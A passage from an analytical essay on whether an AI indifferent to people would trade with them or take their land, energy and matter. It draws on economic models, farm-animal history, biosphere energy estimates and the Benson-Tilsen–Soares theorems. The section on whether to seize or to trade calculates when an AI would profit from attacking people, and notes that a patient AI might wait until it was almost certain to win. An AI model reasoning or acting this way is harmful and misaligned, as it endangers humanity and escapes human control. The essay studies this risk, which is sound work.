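Sylvania gets the best possible price in that case, but Freedonia no longer gains anything from the trade. Wages in Restrepo's model work the same way. Suppose replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes five units of computing power, and each unit could otherwise produce $2 of output. The nurse can earn up to $10 an hour, because that is what her work saves. At that wage, her employer would do equally well using a computer, and so loses nothing if she leaves. The title of his paper refers to the fact that hardly anyone in his model would notice if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

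Because computing power keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, the share of income that goes to wages falls towards zero, though that could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can do about 10²¹ operations a second, and that one human brain does the equivalent of up to 10¹⁸. At that upper estimate, eight billion brains would do nearly 10²⁸. Total computing power would have to grow almost a billionfold before wages were certain, under his formula, to be below 1% of income. If computing power doubled every year, that would take about 30 years.

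Workers can earn a small share of a huge economy and still be paid well. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, as long as labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If wages did fall below that level, workers could set up a zone without AI, work as people did before, and produce more than they were earning outside. He acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone also needs other scarce resources, because the workers would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He thinks this danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

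A zone without AI would need farmland, water and fuel, so the exception covers the resources people most need to survive. The model also takes the number of people as given and leaves out their need for food, which is the assumption Yudkowsky objected to. Restrepo's result is therefore good evidence that human work could keep some value for ever, but it doesn't show whether people could live on what they earned.

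In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the model as a formal version of the hope that an AI would find people worth trading with. Fradkin doubts that we can learn much about the next hundred years from results about the very long run. After reading the paper, Benzell raised his estimate of the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today from 70% to 71%.

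### When land is the limit

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) adds the missing resource. It uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to one. If AGI can do any job, each new AI system adds to L. Investment can expand K, but nobody can make more land.

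Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. Output grows about 500-fold, so output per worker and wages both halve. Better technology could easily make up for that, since doubling A would restore wages. This is why Epoch AI thinks wages might keep rising for many years after AGI.

Land, however, becomes 500 times more expensive when the same area produces 500 times the output, so half the old wage rents only a thousandth as much of it. This threatens survival, because a person needs a certain area of farmland to eat. Raising A doesn't change the ratio, since it increases wages and rents in the same proportion. Technology could still help by reducing the area needed to feed someone, for example by growing food in stacked layers under lamps, though that would use a lot of energy. These figures assume that land always receives the same share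 of income, which may be wrong for an economy so unlike today's.

In the past, subsistence set a floor under wages, because if pay fell too low, workers died and the survivors' labor became more valuable. An Epoch AI article argues that AI systems would remove this floor. If they could run on less energy than people need, their numbers could keep growing after people could no longer afford food. The article puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

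Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI makes output 32% higher by 2030 and wages for mental work 11.5% lower than they would otherwise have been, while other wages grow faster. This fits the earlier finding that AI systems still need people for physical work.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants, usually meaning that ants are too weak and have nothing to offer. Katja Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks this explanation is wrong, because ants could do plenty of useful work. They could clean the insides of pipes, look for smoke inside walls, chase other insects off crops, or leave people's houses when asked.

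She estimates the cost of hiring ants. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She allows $5 in case they want more than subsistence. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass in about three weeks, or 70 grams a day, which she guesses is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants could therefore keep the floor clean for $5 a day, whereas a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

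Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell ants what to do or promise them payment, and ants may lack the memory to keep an agreement. She thinks the comparison fails for AI systems and people because they can talk to each other.

Grace is right about the ants, and her argument refutes the idea that great power makes trade pointless. But people may not be in the ants' position, because ants can do things that no human or machine now does as cheaply. If a small robot could clean the cafeteria for $2 a day, nobody would pay talking ants $5 to do it, or even the $3 they need for food. Grace acknowledges that AI systems will probably do everything people can at some point, and that people will then be less useful to them than talking ants would be to us. She adds that this may happen long after AI systems become powerful, leaving people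 with niche jobs in the meantime.

Communication doesn't guarantee trade either. Dogs understand commands and rewards, but people own them and breed them for human purposes instead of bargaining with them.

Grace's strongest example of a possible trade is an offer to leave, which even a creature with no skills can make. A householder might put a plate of honey in the garden if that would get the ants out of the kitchen. But the householder would do this only if honey cost less than poison, and the ants can accept only because they can live in the garden. People could make the same offer to an AI system that wanted a particular valley, but if it wanted the whole planet, they would need somewhere else to live.

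### Whether to seize or to trade

Trade with people also has to benefit an AI system more than taking their resources would. The essay *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* describes a person who uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs five joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves ten. But the AI could make 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one, so it would gain far more by taking that energy.

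Suppose the person makes 100 videos a day. Trading for them saves the AI 1,000 joules, whereas taking the person's energy supply would bring in a million. If the AI lost only that day's trade when an attack failed, it would do better to attack whenever its chance of success exceeded one in 1,000. The essay puts the threshold at one in 50,000, but at those odds an attack would bring in only 20 joules on average, less than the trade.

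The threshold changes a great deal if people can retaliate. Suppose the AI would also lose a million joules if its attempt failed, the same amount it would gain if it succeeded. It would then need a 50.05% chance of success, compared with 50% if there were no trade. Nearly all of the person's safety therefore comes from the ability to retaliate rather than from trade.

Trade protects people even less over longer periods. Over 1,000 days, the energy would be worth a billion joules to the AI and the trade only a million. If the AI would still lose a million joules by failing, on top of the lost trade, it would attack even if its chance of winning were only about one in 500. A patient AI might do better to keep trading and wait until it was almost certain to win. Failure would remain a serious deterrent if people would then shut the AI down for good, because the AI would be risking its whole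 future.

The essay argues that this calculation is consistent with countries mostly trading with weaker neighbours instead of invading them, because no country is hundreds of times more productive than another at everything. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which a war would damage and an occupier would struggle to use. Leaders also have to persuade their own citizens to fight. An AI system that could replace the people and rebuild the infrastructure would have less to lose by invading.

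Trade has offered less protection when one side was much stronger and mainly wanted land. Europeans bought furs from Native Americans for centuries, often to both sides' benefit, but Europeans and their descendants still took most of the land. Yudkowsky observes that Native Americans' labour wasn't necessarily more profitable to the newcomers than their land. Native Americans who kept their land for longer often did so because they were strong enough to make it hard to take, or because the newcomers needed them as allies against a rival power.

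## Horses, hens and cattle as precedents

People have kept horses, hens and cattle mainly because they were useful, so their history is some evidence of how far usefulness protects a living thing. Pessimists about AI cite the collapse in horse numbers after engines arrived. Optimists reply that there are still millions of horses and that people have not killed all the cows.

### Horses

American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958, a fall of 87%, according to US Department of Agriculture figures in Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959). Meanwhile, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, according to the farm news service Southeast AgNet (2026).

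A horse in 1950 could pull a plough as well as a horse in 1920, but its work was worth less because a tractor could do it faster and for less money. In a 1943 study in the South, farmers who used a tractor instead of mules cut their operating costs per acre by up to half for some tasks. A horse's work often no longer covered the cost of keeping it, and people's wages would likewise have to cover their living costs.

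The animals lasted longest where tractors saved the least. Mule numbers peaked in 1925, ten years after horse numbers, according to *Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944. Farmers used mules mainly in the South, where labour was cheap and many farms grew too little cotton or tobacco to justify buying a tractor and its implements. But of the farms that still used horses or mules in 1956, about two-thirds used them on fewer than ten days that year.

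Slaughter explains part of the decline. In 1940, federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food, equal to 6% of that year's fall in numbers. From 1948 to 1958 they killed about 2.7 million, equal to about 40% of the fall, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

The number of horses can also fall without anyone killing a healthy one. It fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940, or about 3% a year. If a horse lives for 20 years, about 5% of a herd dies of old age each year, so the herd shrinks by 3% a year if farmers replace only two in five of the horses that die. From 1950 to 1958 the number fell faster, by about 10% a year and 57% in total. Old age would have removed only about 40% of an evenly aged herd in those eight years, even if farmers had stopped breeding horses altogether.

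Horses have since become more common again. The United States had an estimated 6.65 million in 2023, although this includes horses kept off farms, which Csorba left out. Their owners keep them mainly for riding, sport and company. A tractor can't replace a horse for someone who wants to ride, so the recovery shows that horse numbers can grow when people want the animals themselves and not just their pulling power.

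### Hens and meat chickens

Nobody has yet found a cheaper way to make eggs or chicken meat than to keep chickens, and their usefulness has kept their population high, at more than 20 billion. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use chickens to illustrate that this usefulness protects little besides their numbers. Farmers bred hens that laid faster and birds that grew more meat, and some modern chickens have breasts so large that they cannot walk.

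Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) measured how far breeding has changed meat chickens. At the University of Alberta, they raised 180 chicks from each of three strains. Breeders had left one strain unselected since 1957 and another since 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. All the birds got the same modern feed and housing, so the differences between the strains come from breeding.

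| | 1957 strain | 1978 strain | 2005 strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at 56 days | 905 g | 1,808 g | 4,202 g |
| Feed per gram of weight gained, first 42 days | 2.88 g | 1.90 g | 1.67 g |
| Feed per gram of breast meat, days 22 to 56 | 28.2 g | 17.0 g | 9.4 g |

The 1957 birds wasted a lot of feed, so the table understates how efficiently they digested it. Even so, a farmer who wanted 4.2 kg of chicken in eight weeks would need one bird of the 2005 strain or nearly five of the 1957 strain. Chickens remained the best means of making chicken meat, but farmers replaced the 1957 birds with better ones, as the symmetry-loving AI might replace the people now alive. The 1957 strain survives in small research flocks.

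Breeding for growth has also affected the birds' health. According to *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude*, their muscles now grow faster than the hearts and lungs that supply them with oxygen, making the birds prone to ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* cautions that rapid growth does not inevitably cause circulatory failure. The birds also live much shorter lives. Meat chickens now reach market weight at five or six weeks, down from 10 to 12 in the 1950s, according to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*.

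Healthier chickens use more resources. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* compares today's fast-growing chickens, which reach 2.2 kg in 34 or 35 days, with a slower-growing bird bred for better welfare, which would take 56 days and need 27% more feed energy. A producer could lose one in five of the fast-growing birds the day before slaughter and still use less feed energy per kilogram of meat than with slower-growing birds that all survived. A producer who cared only about meat would therefore protect the birds' health only as far as illness reduced output.

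The wild junglefowl from which chickens descend lays perhaps 10 to 15 eggs a year, while a commercial hen lays about 300. Many American producers keep hens in cages that allow each bird about 67 square inches, less than three-quarters of a sheet of letter paper. Hatcheries kill most male chicks of laying strains within a day or so of hatching, because they don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

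Some hens now live in better conditions. The European Union banned the barest cages in 2012, and Californians voted in 2018 to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. These rules make eggs more expensive to produce, so they were not adopted to make eggs cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such pressure on farms depends on people with some power caring directly about the chickens.

### Cattle and their substitutes

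Yudkowsky and Soares predict that if people were better at rearranging atoms, they would keep far fewer cows, because beef takes so much farmland. Several companies are trying to make beef substitutes, so readers can compare the prediction with those companies' progress.

One substitute is cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks. The first cultivated burger, in 2013, cost €250,000 (The Week, 2026, *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry*). In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) recalls sharing one chicken nugget with a friend in 2016 and guesses that it cost about $15,000. The nugget came from Uma Valeti, who now runs Upside Foods. In November 2026, Upside Foods expanded its sales of cultivated chicken to restaurants, offices and universities in California, at about the price of premium organic chicken (Ataman, 2026, *Cultivated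 meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*).

That is a huge fall in price, but the product also contains soy protein and pea fibre, and we can't tell from its price what it costs to make. Upside says its tanks can produce over a million pounds a year. A million pounds would supply about 10,000 Americans, who each eat about 100 pounds of chicken a year.

The consultancy Arthur D. Little expects cultivated meat to cost less than €10 a kilogram soon, according to FoodNavigator's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026). In the European Union, beef cost €7.60 a kilogram in February 2026 and chicken €2.92. At just under €10, cultivated meat would cost about 30% more than beef but more than three times as much as chicken.

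The main technical dispute has been over the cost of the liquid that feeds the cells. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird argued that it could not cost less than $1 a litre, which would keep cultivated meat above $16 a kilogram, according to Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed*. Arthur D. Little now puts the liquid at close to €0.20 a litre, which, if correct, means Humbird's minimum no longer holds.

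Low projected costs have not always led to a working business, though. The French company Gourmey (2025) announced a cost of $3.43 a pound (about $7.56 a kilogram), but this figure came from a model of its production system, which Arthur D. Little checked. The Science Museum Group describes another projection of $6.20 a pound for chicken from a hypothetical plant using Believer Meats' bioreactors. Believer stopped operating in December 2025, and investment in the sector fell from $989 million in 2021 to $82.6 million in 2025, according to AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive*.

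Other companies make milk proteins with engineered microbes, a process called precision fermentation. Roland Berger's *The promise of precision fermentation* estimates a cost of about €50 a kilogram, even with very large tanks and much better yields. Whey hydrolysate, a processed milk protein, typically sells for less than €15. Food Ingredients First reports that many early products containing fermented whey, such as Brave Robot ice cream, have disappeared from shops.

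Companies are still pursuing fermentation. The French firm Verley raised $38 million in February to make more whey protein, according to FoodNavigator's *Why investors are turning to cow-free dairy* (2026). The American cheesemaker Leprino plans to use fermented casein, the main protein in cheese, but will use it alongside cows' milk, according to the dairy site The Bullvine. Hens may face competition too. An executive at Every, which makes egg-white protein by fermentation, told BakeryAndSnacks that the food processor ADM is investing in factory capacity for fermented protein (*A new protein contender emerges as whey prices surge*, 2026).

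A substitute for one of an animal's products does not necessarily replace the animal. Whey is left over from making cheese, for example, so cows would still be needed for the cheese even if microbes made the whey. But losing the income from one product can make an animal unprofitable. Suppose a cow's milk earns $80 a week as cheese and $20 as whey, and the cow costs $90 a week to keep. If microbes took over the whey market, the cow would no longer pay for itself unless cheese became more expensive. Likewise, a person who was useful to an AI system in several ways could come to need more resources than their remaining work was worth, well before machines had taken over everything the person did.

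None of these products has noticeably reduced the number of cattle yet, so the prediction remains untested. Progress so far supports the weaker claim that cattle are still farmed because biology is hard to imitate with present technology. Cultivated meat is still a tiny business thirteen years after the first burger, so people too might remain the best means to some things for longer than a list of possible substitutes suggests.

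American dairy cows became much less numerous because farmers bred and fed them to give more milk, and so needed fewer of them. The United States had about 25 million dairy cows in the mid-1940s and has fewer than 10 million today, although it produces about twice as much milk. Useful animals can therefore decline in number even when they have no substitute, if demand grows more slowly than the output of each animal. Chickens avoided this because demand grew as fast as the output of each bird. Likewise, an AI system that made human workers three times as productive would need fewer of them unless it had three times as much work for them.

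### How people differ from farm animals

People can protect themselves in ways that no farm animal can. A horse could not own a field, so it depended on farmers for hay even when they no longer needed its work. A person who loses a job may still own a house or shares, and can vote for a government that promises an income. People also decide for themselves how many children to have, whereas farmers decided how many foals to breed.

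People can also organize against a technology that threatens them. Florida and Texas have banned the sale of cultivated meat, partly to protect ranchers. Ranchers could lobby for those laws. If the cattle benefited at all, it was only because the ranchers' income depended on them.

But a ban works only on companies that obey the law or can be made to. The argument's second premise is that people cannot stop the AI system, so property and votes would protect people only if the system respected them. People's ability to organize is a better reason to doubt that they would ever let an AI system become impossible to stop.

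People also design the systems that might replace them, whereas horses had no say in the design of tractors. Developers can try to build AI systems that care about people, and governments can forbid the ones that seem dangerous. But many separate choices can produce a result nobody chose. No farmer decided that the country should have 22 million fewer horses and mules. Each bought a tractor because it saved money, and companies that replace workers with AI have a similar incentive.

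People can also learn new jobs, whereas horses had little to offer except muscle. This helps only until machines can do the new jobs too. The horses had one advantage over people facing an indifferent optimizer, because farmers cared about more than output. In 1956, about 15% of the horses and mules on American farms did no farm work or were used only for riding. An agent that cared only about crops would have got rid of them and used their pasture for something else.

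Optimists can fairly point out that people spend a great deal on animals they do not need. Some of people's affection for animals may have grown out of usefulness, since they worked alongside horses for thousands of years and many came to love them. An AI system that spent years working with people might come to value them too. But humans evolved to form attachments, and nobody knows whether training would give an AI system anything similar. Human affection has also been selective. In the 1950s, Americans fed their pet dogs and cats the meat of many horses that farmers no longer needed.

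## How much matter and energy people and the biosphere hold

When farm horses' work lost its value, they were still worth something as meat, and some ended up as dog food. Yudkowsky's remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else implies that people also have value as material, apart from their work. Published estimates of what bodies weigh and contain are good enough to work out how large that value is.

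### Human bodies as material

By weight, a human body is roughly three-fifths oxygen, a fifth carbon and a tenth hydrogen. Most of the rest is nitrogen, calcium and phosphorus. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* that the world's eight billion people average about 54 kg each, or 430 million tonnes in total. The Earth's crust weighs about 2.8 × 10²² kg, some 65 billion times as much. A layer of rock a thousandth of a millimetre thick, scraped from all the world's land, would weigh about as much as humanity.

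Measuring bodies by weight alone may understate their value as a resource, because they contain some elements in much higher concentrations than rock does. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines how fast self-replicating microscopic robots could consume all life on Earth. Freitas assumed the robots would be made largely of carbon, which makes up about 23% of a human body but only 0.03% of the crust. He thought they would use living things as raw material because living things supply both carbon and fuel, while ordinary rock contains very little usable energy.

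Human bodies are a very small source of carbon and phosphorus. All of them together contain about 0.09 billion tonnes of carbon, which is roughly what people release in three days by burning fossil fuels. Freitas puts the carbon dissolved in the sea at 38,000 billion tonnes and the carbon in coal at 10,000 to 20,000 billion. Phosphorus is scarcer, but by his figures one cubic kilometre of average rock contains as much of it as all human bodies do.

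Bodies also contain chemical energy. Cole (2017), in *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic*, added up the fat and protein in each part of the body, using chemical analyses of four men. On average, the men weighed 66 kg and contained about 144,000 kilocalories, or 0.6 billion joules. At the same energy per kilogram, a 54 kg person contains 0.49 billion joules, about as much as 15 litres of petrol.

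The bodies of eight billion people hold 3.9 × 10¹⁸ joules of chemical energy. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ W, so it delivers that much energy in 22 seconds. If everyone held as much energy as Cole's average man, it would take 27 seconds. Burning the bodies would yield less, because each contains some 30 kg of water, and evaporating that takes about 75 million joules.

Cole asked whether Stone Age people ate each other mainly for food, as archaeologists had often assumed. He calculated that one man's muscles would feed a group of 25 men for about half a day, while a horse's would feed them for more than three days and a mammoth's for 60 days. Human prey could also fight back, run away or outwit the hunters. Humans were therefore an inefficient source of food even for hunters with stone tools, and Cole concluded that the motives for cannibalism were more likely social or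 cultural.

### Why people make poor batteries

In *The Matrix*, machines use people's body heat as a power source. A person gives off about 100 W of heat, but all of it comes from food, which the machines have to supply. People would be worth keeping for power only if they turned food into useful energy better than devices do.

Heat can do work only by flowing from something warm to something cooler, and the laws of thermodynamics limit how much of it an engine can convert:

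maximum share = 1 − (temperature of the surroundings / temperature of the source)

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. A body at 37 °C is at 310 K and a room at 20 °C is at 293 K, so the maximum is 1 − 293/310, or about 5.5%. From 100 W of food, the machines could get at most 5.5 W of useful power. A real engine would get less, because skin is several degrees cooler than the inside of the body and some heat leaves in water vapor from sweat and breath.

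A power station that burned the same food at 35% efficiency would produce 35 W, over six times as much, because its furnace is hundreds of degrees hotter than its surroundings. Putting the pods somewhere at 0 °C would raise the limit only to 12%, and the people inside would need good insulation to avoid burning extra food to keep warm.

The machines would do better to have people pedal bicycles to generate power. A person who pedals at 75 W for eight hours produces 0.6 kWh. Muscles turn about a quarter of the energy they use into work, so the pedalling takes 2.4 kWh of food, on top of the roughly 2 kWh the person needs to stay alive. The overall efficiency is about 14%, less than half that of the power station.

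The body heat of all eight billion people would give the machines at most 44 billion watts, a little over 1% of the electricity the world now generates, and they would have to supply 800 billion watts of food to get it. Feeding the dead to the living, as the machines do in the film, wouldn't keep the system going for long. Cole's average man contains enough energy to feed another man for 60 days, so someone who spent 40 years in a pod would need more than 240 bodies. The film also gives the machines a form of nuclear fusion, so they wouldn't need the people.

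### The energy in the biosphere

Human bodies are a tiny part of living matter. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon all living things contain. They estimated a total of 550 billion tonnes, of which plants hold 450 billion and people 0.06 billion.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the energy in this living matter to argue that an indifferent AI system would be unlikely to ignore the places where people live. They write that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds 10⁸ joules in living things. Both figures come from Freitas. For sunlight, he counted only the visible light that reaches the ground in an eight-hour day. For living things, he multiplied 10 kg of living matter per square metre by 10⁷ joules per kilogram.

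In the newer census, Bar-On and colleagues estimate that living things on land contain about 470 billion tonnes of carbon, and they say that doubling the carbon gives the dry weight. That makes 940 billion tonnes, or 6.3 kg per square metre of land. Dry wood contains about 19 million joules per kilogram, so an average square metre holds about 1.2 × 10⁸ joules. Freitas's figure is therefore about right, although partly by luck. He took the total carbon in living things to be twice the current estimate, and the total weight he derived from it would give over 30 kg per square metre instead of 10.

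The same method gives 2.1 × 10²² joules for the whole biosphere, which is as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 1.4 days. Freitas's total was nearly five times as high, because he started with twice the carbon and used the energy content of dry wood for a weight that included water. Bar-On and colleagues think their total could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 either way, so the true figure is probably between 0.8 and 2.3 days of sunlight.

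This may seem to contradict Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose figures imply ten days. But the number of days depends on which sunlight one counts.

| Sunlight counted | Time to match the living matter on land |
|---|---|
| Visible light on the same land, eight hours a day | 12 days |
| All light that reaches the ground on the same land | 7 to 8 days |
| All light arriving above the same land, before air and clouds block some of it | 4 days |
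| All light arriving at the whole Earth, including the oceans | 1.2 days |

By any of these measures, burning every forest would give a system less energy than two weeks of sunlight, and it could do this only once. According to Freitas, photosynthesis stores energy at about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ W, less than a thousandth of the sunlight that arrives, whereas an ordinary solar panel converts about a fifth of the light that hits it.

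Covering the ground with solar panels would provide much more energy than burning the plants that grow on it. Burning the living matter on an average square metre in a power station would yield about 42 million joules of electricity. A solar panel on the same square metre would produce that much in 13 days and keep working for decades.

Making a panel, however, takes roughly the energy it produces in its first year. An AI system could get that energy from living matter, which lies on the surface and burns in air. Burning the plants on about 28 square metres of average land would provide enough energy to make one square metre of panel. This is the best case for using the biosphere as fuel, but coal would serve the same purpose.

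A system might instead turn living matter into machines. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would take about 100 million joules. The system would then have to burn more than five kilograms of dry wood for every kilogram it built, so it would use most of the biosphere as fuel. He also cites a theoretical estimate of 0.1 million joules per kilogram, at which living matter would supply more than enough energy, but he knew of no design that could come close to that figure.

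### Larger stocks of energy and matter

Other materials on Earth contain far more energy than living things do. The table shows each stock as the time sunlight takes to deliver the same amount of energy to Earth. The figures for uranium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) assume that a system could extract all the uranium and deuterium in the sea and release all their nuclear energy.

| Stock | Energy in joules | Equivalent in sunlight |
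|---|---|---|
| All human bodies | 3.9 × 10¹⁸ | 22 seconds |
| The whole biosphere | 2.1 × 10²² | 1.4 days |
| Coal, from Freitas's estimate of its carbon | 3 to 7 × 10²³ | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Uranium in seawater | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 65 years |
| Deuterium in seawater | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 3 million years |

The last two are much harder to use than wood. Seawater contains about 3.3 parts per billion of uranium, so an extraction plant would have to process some 300,000 tonnes of water to get one kilogram. Known deposits on land are richer but hold only about eight million tonnes. Today's reactors release less than 1% of the energy in mined uranium. With those reactors, the known deposits would provide about a sixth as much energy as the biosphere contains. Reactors that used all of the uranium would provide about 30 times as much as the biosphere.

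Fusing deuterium alone is even harder than the kinds of fusion most companies are now attempting. But if a system could do it, the gap would be even larger, since the sea's deuterium would provide nearly 800 million times the energy in all living things.

Human bodies also contain deuterium. The hydrogen in a 54 kg person includes about 1.7 grams of it, and fusing that could release more than 1,000 times the body's chemical energy. A more advanced system could therefore get more energy from a body, but it could also get more from other matter. About 48 litres of seawater contain the same amount of deuterium, so a system with fusion would get slightly less energy from a person than from the person's weight in seawater. A system that could convert any matter completely into energy would get the same amount from a person as from 54 kg of gravel.

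Asteroids are a better source of material than people for building in space. Those in the main belt, between Mars and Jupiter, have a total mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, over five billion times that of humanity. They are distant and spread out, which is a serious drawback for a system still confined to Earth. But lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 million joules, seven times the chemical energy in a kilogram of human body, so a system building in space would have little reason to use people's atoms.

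Even with these larger stocks available, an AI system might not leave the biosphere alone. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out, it could use both, and whether it also took the biosphere's matter and energy would depend on what it had to give up to get them.

### What people and machines would compete for

People occupy and use far more resources than their bodies contain. The world has about 4.8 billion hectares of farmland, two-thirds of it pasture, or about 6,000 square metres per person. Land receives an average of about 184 W of sunlight per square metre at ground level, so each person's share of farmland receives 1.1 million watts. That share receives as much energy in seven and a half minutes as the person's body contains, so anyone looking for energy would want the land and have no use for the person.

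A system with fusion would not need the sunlight, but it would still have to get rid of heat. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it gets warmer. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) puts human energy use in 1998 at 1.2 × 10¹³ W, or about 0.02 W per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 W per square metre. Fusion plants producing about 160 times the 1998 figure would therefore warm the planet about as much as doubling its carbon dioxide. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight they absorb.

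People and machines may tolerate very different temperatures. By the formula Freitas used in 2000, the Earth could shed roughly 10¹⁶ W of extra heat if its surface warmed by 4 °C, and about 3.7 × 10¹⁷ W, 37 times as much, if its surface reached the boiling point of water. The formula is crude, since it ignores greenhouse gases and treats the Earth as a black ball that absorbs all sunlight. Still, it shows how much more energy a system could use on Earth if it didn't have to keep the planet cool enough for people. However, today's computer chips become less reliable when they run hot, so a system that relied on similar chips might have reason to keep the Earth cool or build elsewhere.

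Competition for water is more local. The sea contains about 1.36 × 10²¹ kg of water, and removing all its deuterium would leave it almost unchanged, because only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium. Fresh water is much scarcer, and evaporating it is a cheap way to cool machines. A site that shed a billion watts by evaporation would use about 36 million litres a day, enough for the household needs of 240,000 people at 150 litres each. A coastal site could use seawater instead.

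Taken literally, Yudkowsky's remark about atoms is true but is a weak argument, because human bodies contain so little of anything an AI system could want. He was imagining an AI that could rearrange the whole solar system, and people's atoms would be a trivial part of that material. The stronger version of the argument is that people need land, sunlight, fresh water and a planet that stays cool. An AI system that took enough of these would kill people even if it had no use for their bodies.

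## When an agent that is indifferent to people takes their resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded from a mathematical model that an agent indifferent to people would strip people's surroundings of resources whenever this brought in more than it used up. They built the model partly to examine claims like that of the physicist Frank Tipler, who has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. On that view, an AI system might not take people's land, sunlight and water even if it could use them.

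### A universe divided into regions

The formal definition of indifference comes from a model in which an agent adds up the values of separate regions of the universe. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which it divides among the regions. The actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it allocates there, just as a farmer needs fuel to run a tractor. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones, and any returned or new resources join the pool for the next step. A technology counts as a resource if it makes new actions possible. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent no influence over a distant region until it has spent the resources needed to get there.

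The agent picks a strategy (a full sequence of actions and allocations) that gives the highest total value when it halts. One region can affect another only through the pool, so an agent indifferent to a region acts there only to get resources to use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if every action in it returns all the resources that went in and at least one action also produces something new. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. Their example of a plan that recovers its inputs is making solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as went into them. Strictly, panels fit the definition only if a single step is long enough for them to generate that energy, because each action has to return its inputs by the next step.

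### The three theorems

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to region i. Suppose that region contains a cheap lunch that needs only resources one of the agent's best strategies doesn't use elsewhere. Then at least one best strategy gets new resources from region i, because adding the cheap lunch doesn't change the other regions and nothing that happens in region i affects the agent's score. But this means only that taking the resources doesn't lower the score, so the agent might also leave the region alone.

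Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the agent is certain to take something. Let u be the highest score it can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Let b be a plan for the other regions that does need such resources, and let U(b) be its score there. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region i supplies the resources, using nothing that b needs elsewhere. If the agent is indifferent to region i and

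U(b) > u

then every best strategy gets new resources from region i.

Because the agent is indifferent to region i, the region adds the same amount, k, to the score of every strategy. Without new resources from region i, a strategy scores at most u + k. The agent could instead combine b with the cheap lunch and score U(b) + k, which is higher. Therefore, a strategy that gets nothing new from region i cannot be the best.

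Theorem 3 extends this to agents that care about the region to some extent. Let Δ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the score. If

U(b) > u + Δ

then every best strategy still gets new resources from region i. Suppose the other regions can yield 10 points on their own and 14 with resources from region i. If the state of region i matters by at most 3 points, the agent is certain to take something, because 14 is more than 13. If it could matter by 5 points, the theorem doesn't settle what the agent does.

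All three theorems are about getting *something* from a region. An agent that bought timber from people would also get new resources from their region, so Theorem 2 doesn't by itself imply that people lose anything. The danger comes from the further assumption that the agent uses whichever method brings in the most resources.

### An example with six bits

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X for good and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

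Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. The agent's home region starts at 000 and has a weight of 1. People live in the other region, which starts at 101, and they want it to stay at 101. The agent has no stored energy.

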